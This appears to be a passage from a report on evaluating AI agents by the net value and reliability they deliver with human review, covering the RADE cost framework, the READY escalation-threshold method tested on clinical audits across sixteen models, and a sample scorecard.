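net value = value of correct completions − λ × (inference + retries + review + priced failures)

The number λ converts costs into the units used for value, and equals 1 if both are in dollars. The cost of priced failures is the probability of each kind multiplied by the damage it does. A request counts as a correct completion whether the agent or a person completed it.

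Refunds issued in error and wasted staff time can go into this sum. The operator leaves out severe clinical errors and leaks of sensitive personal data, because any price for them would be arbitrary, and instead sets a maximum probability for each. The operator also sets limits on delay, exposure of private data and computing capacity. After ruling out every system that breaks a limit, the operator picks the remaining system with the highest net value, so no saving in labor can make up for too many severe failures.

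Suppose a correct completion in the running example is worth $20 and employees get 90% of escalated cases right. Before inference and retry costs, the net value per request is $13.30 at the strict setting, $13.95 at the middle one and $11.20 at the loose one. The middle setting has the highest value, but it makes 5 serious automatic mistakes per 1,000 requests. If the limit is 2, the operator has to use the strict setting.

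*RADE* subtracts costs instead of dividing by them because a ratio favors systems that do very little. In its example, each correct completion is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request, and another completes 90% at $0.10.

| | Completes 20% | Completes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Value divided by cost | 20 | 9 |
| Net value per request | $0.19 | $0.80 |
| Cost per correct completion | $0.05 | $0.11 |

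Almost any operator would choose the system that completes 90%, but it scores worse on the ratio and on cost per correct completion, which vendors like to quote. The paper therefore recommends reporting cost per correct completion only alongside the completion rate, or comparing only systems that complete some minimum share of requests.

Hard limits can be gamed as well. An operator can set a loose limit, or give a severe failure a price instead of a limit, so that savings can outweigh it. *RADE* acknowledges this and argues that operators shouldn't set the prices and limits alone. Operators should at least publish both with reasons, and count damage to everyone affected. The limits should also hold for each affected group separately.

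Showing that an agent meets a limit also takes much more evidence than estimating an average. Agent A made one serious mistake in 1,000 requests at the strict setting, which is within the limit of 2 per 1,000. But the 95% upper bound on its rate is almost 5 per 1,000, so the true rate could still be above the limit. Even with no serious mistakes, it would take about 1,500 requests to show at the same confidence level that the rate is within the limit.

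*RADE* presents a conceptual framework and doesn't test it on a deployed system. The argument against ratios still holds because it relies only on arithmetic. We don't know whether companies that followed the framework would choose better systems.

### Finding the cheapest oversight that meets a target

*READY or Not*, from Scale AI, tests a similar approach on real data. The operator defines success for a particular kind of work, lists the possible oversight policies and sets a reliability target. Reliability covers the whole system, including cases that people settle. READY picks the cheapest policy that meets the target on one set of cases, freezes it, and tests it on a separate set. The policy qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reaches the target.

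The researchers applied this to clinical audits. An agent reads a patient's records and answers a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or say that data are missing or that the case is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence, and answers with confidence below a threshold go to a clinician. Sixteen systems each worked through 750 cases. The researchers used 375 of the cases to choose the thresholds and the other 375 to test them.

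The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the escalated cases right, but no clinicians reviewed them. They set a target of 76% but required an estimate of 81% when choosing each threshold, to leave a safety margin. Over a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with this margin and only 46% without it.

The table orders the systems by how much review they needed to meet the 76% target. Accuracy and AUROC come from the cases used to choose the threshold, and the other columns come from the test cases. The safe-routing rates are calculated from the published figures.

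| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Sent to review | Safe-routing rate | Lower bound on reliability | Break-even review success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 77% | 72.5% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 86% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 86% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 89% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 73.1% | 0.640 | 32.5% | 87% | 81.2% | 74.1% |
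| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 84% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 0.602 | 37.1% | 87% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 71.7% | 0.619 | 38.4% | 89% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 70.4% | 0.618 | 38.7% | 89% | 81.8% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 87% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 0.645 | 41.6% | 84% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.5% | 0.664 | 44.0% | 88% | 81.0% | 78.7% |
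| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5% | 0.628 | 49.1% | 90% | 82.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 94% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 0.661 | 67.7% | 93% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 have nearly equal accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed human review for 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6%. Sonnet 5 handled more cases without review and still had the higher safe-routing rate, because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. With a target of 80%, the gap in review rates widened, to 59.2% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5.

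Accuracy and AUROC were nearly unrelated across the 16 systems, with a correlation of −0.12. AURC mostly tracked accuracy, with a correlation of −0.80, so a buyer who already knows a system's accuracy learns little about its routing from AURC. GLM-5.2 had the best AURC and was the only system that failed to qualify. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%. Reviewers saw so few of its cases that it would have failed even if the reviewers had made no mistakes.

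The target was low. Three systems were 75.7% accurate with no review, and clinicians working alone would score 90% under the paper's assumption. A hospital using a system that just met the target would accept many more wrong audits in exchange for less work.

### Jumps in the amount of review

The number of distinct confidence values ranged from 5 for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 36 for GPT-5.4-mini, so the share of cases sent to review jumps from one usable threshold to the next as the target rises. Opus 5 sent 0.8% of cases to review for a target of 71%, 22.4% for 76% and 37.9% for 80%. Gemini-3.1-Pro's share jumped from 33.6% to 100%, so it met the 76% target only by sending every case to people.

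Gemini-3.1-Pro was also unlucky. Its policy of reviewing 33.6% of cases had a lower bound of 80.8% on the test cases, well above the 76% target. But the policy's estimate on the first set of cases was below the required 81%, and going back to it after seeing the test results would have made the test meaningless.

Jumps can also reverse a comparison. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 have the same accuracy, and Qwen has the better AUROC and AURC, but at one reliability target Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9%. Qwen needed more because its nearest usable threshold gave a reliability of 87.4%, far above that target. At a target of 80%, the two needed almost the same amount of review (61.9% and 61.1%). A buyer should therefore compare systems at several targets.

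### What if reviewers do worse than assumed?

The break-even column gives the lowest review success at which each policy would still qualify. For Sonnet 5, the lower bound of 82.6% is 6.6 points above the target. Reviewers handle 29.6% of its cases, so each point of review success changes the bound by 0.296 points. Review success can therefore fall by about 22 points, from 90% to 67.7%. GPT-5.6-Luna has a break-even of 89.0%, so its review success can fall by only about 1 point. If clinicians got 75% of the escalated audits right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and GPT-5.4 would not.

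The break-even figure is useful because a hospital can check it against its own reviewers' results on escalated cases.

No agent reached 90% reliability on the cases it kept, so the assumed 90% also limits overall system reliability to 90% under any policy. For a target of 85%, the safety margin raised the required estimate to 90%, and every system sent more than 90% of its cases to review.

The researchers repeated the analysis for 31 targets with different assumptions about how often human review succeeds. On average, the systems sent 38.9% of cases to review with perfect reviewers, 53.0% with 90% review success, and 76.3% with 80%. At 80%, the system sent every case to review in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target. An operator who overstates its reviewers' accuracy can therefore make an agent look much more useful than it is.

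The results also depend on how success is defined. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent's procedure had a disqualifying flaw, sometimes even though its answer was correct. Counting these runs as failures raised average review to 69.8%, and at the 76% target it raised review for both Gemini Flash systems from about 38% to 100%. The better router of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 still needed less review, but its advantage shrank from 9.6 points to 5.3.

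The researchers also tried sending every "missing data" or "ambiguous" verdict to review and applying the confidence threshold only to the others. This needed slightly less review on average, 48.9% compared with 53.0%, because those verdicts were right only 49% of the time. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. As in the AskALCF tests, a simple rule about the case did at least as well as confidence alone.

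READY treats every failure as equally bad unless the operator adds a limit on severe losses, and the clinical test didn't include one. The paper suggests limiting the average loss among the worst cases. With 375 test cases, the worst 1% is about four cases, which is far too few for a reliable estimate.

### A scorecard for the running example

Every combined measure leaves out some information, so it is better to publish the separate figures with the total cost. This scorecard covers the middle setting, with all 1,000 requests labeled. It assumes that employees got 90% of the escalated cases right and that 100 of the requests were serious.

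| Measure | Result | Based on | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-routing rate | 96.5% (80% with no escalation) | 965 of 1,000 requests | 95.2% to 97.5% |
| On minor requests | 96.7% | 870 of 900 | 95% to 98% |
| On serious requests | 95% | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
| Auto-resolution rate | 70% | 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% |
| Escalation recall | 82.5% | 165 of 200 | 77% to 87% |
| Escalation precision | 55% | 165 of 300 | 49% to 61% |
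| Review success | 90% | 270 of 300 | 86% to 93% |
| Where the agent's draft was wrong | 84% | 138 of 165 | 77% to 88% |
| System reliability | 93.5% | 935 of 1,000 | 92% to 95% |
| Cost per request | $4.75 | 300 escalations at $5, 65 mistakes at $50 | $4.05 to $5.60 |

Recall and precision need separate rows because routers err in different directions, which a single accuracy figure would hide. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested routers that decide how much computation to use on a math problem. A simple rule based on difficulty used too little on 27.4% of problems and too much on 12.5%, while a language model used too little on 18.0% and too much on 33.3%.

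The $4.75 is higher than the $3.25 calculated earlier for this setting because it includes the 30 mistakes that employees make.

In a live service, the intervals would usually be wider. With 3 mistakes in an audit of 70 automatic resolutions, as in the earlier example, the interval for the safe-routing rate would be about 92% to 99%. Even with every request labeled, the agent may be mishandling anywhere from 2% to 11% of serious requests.
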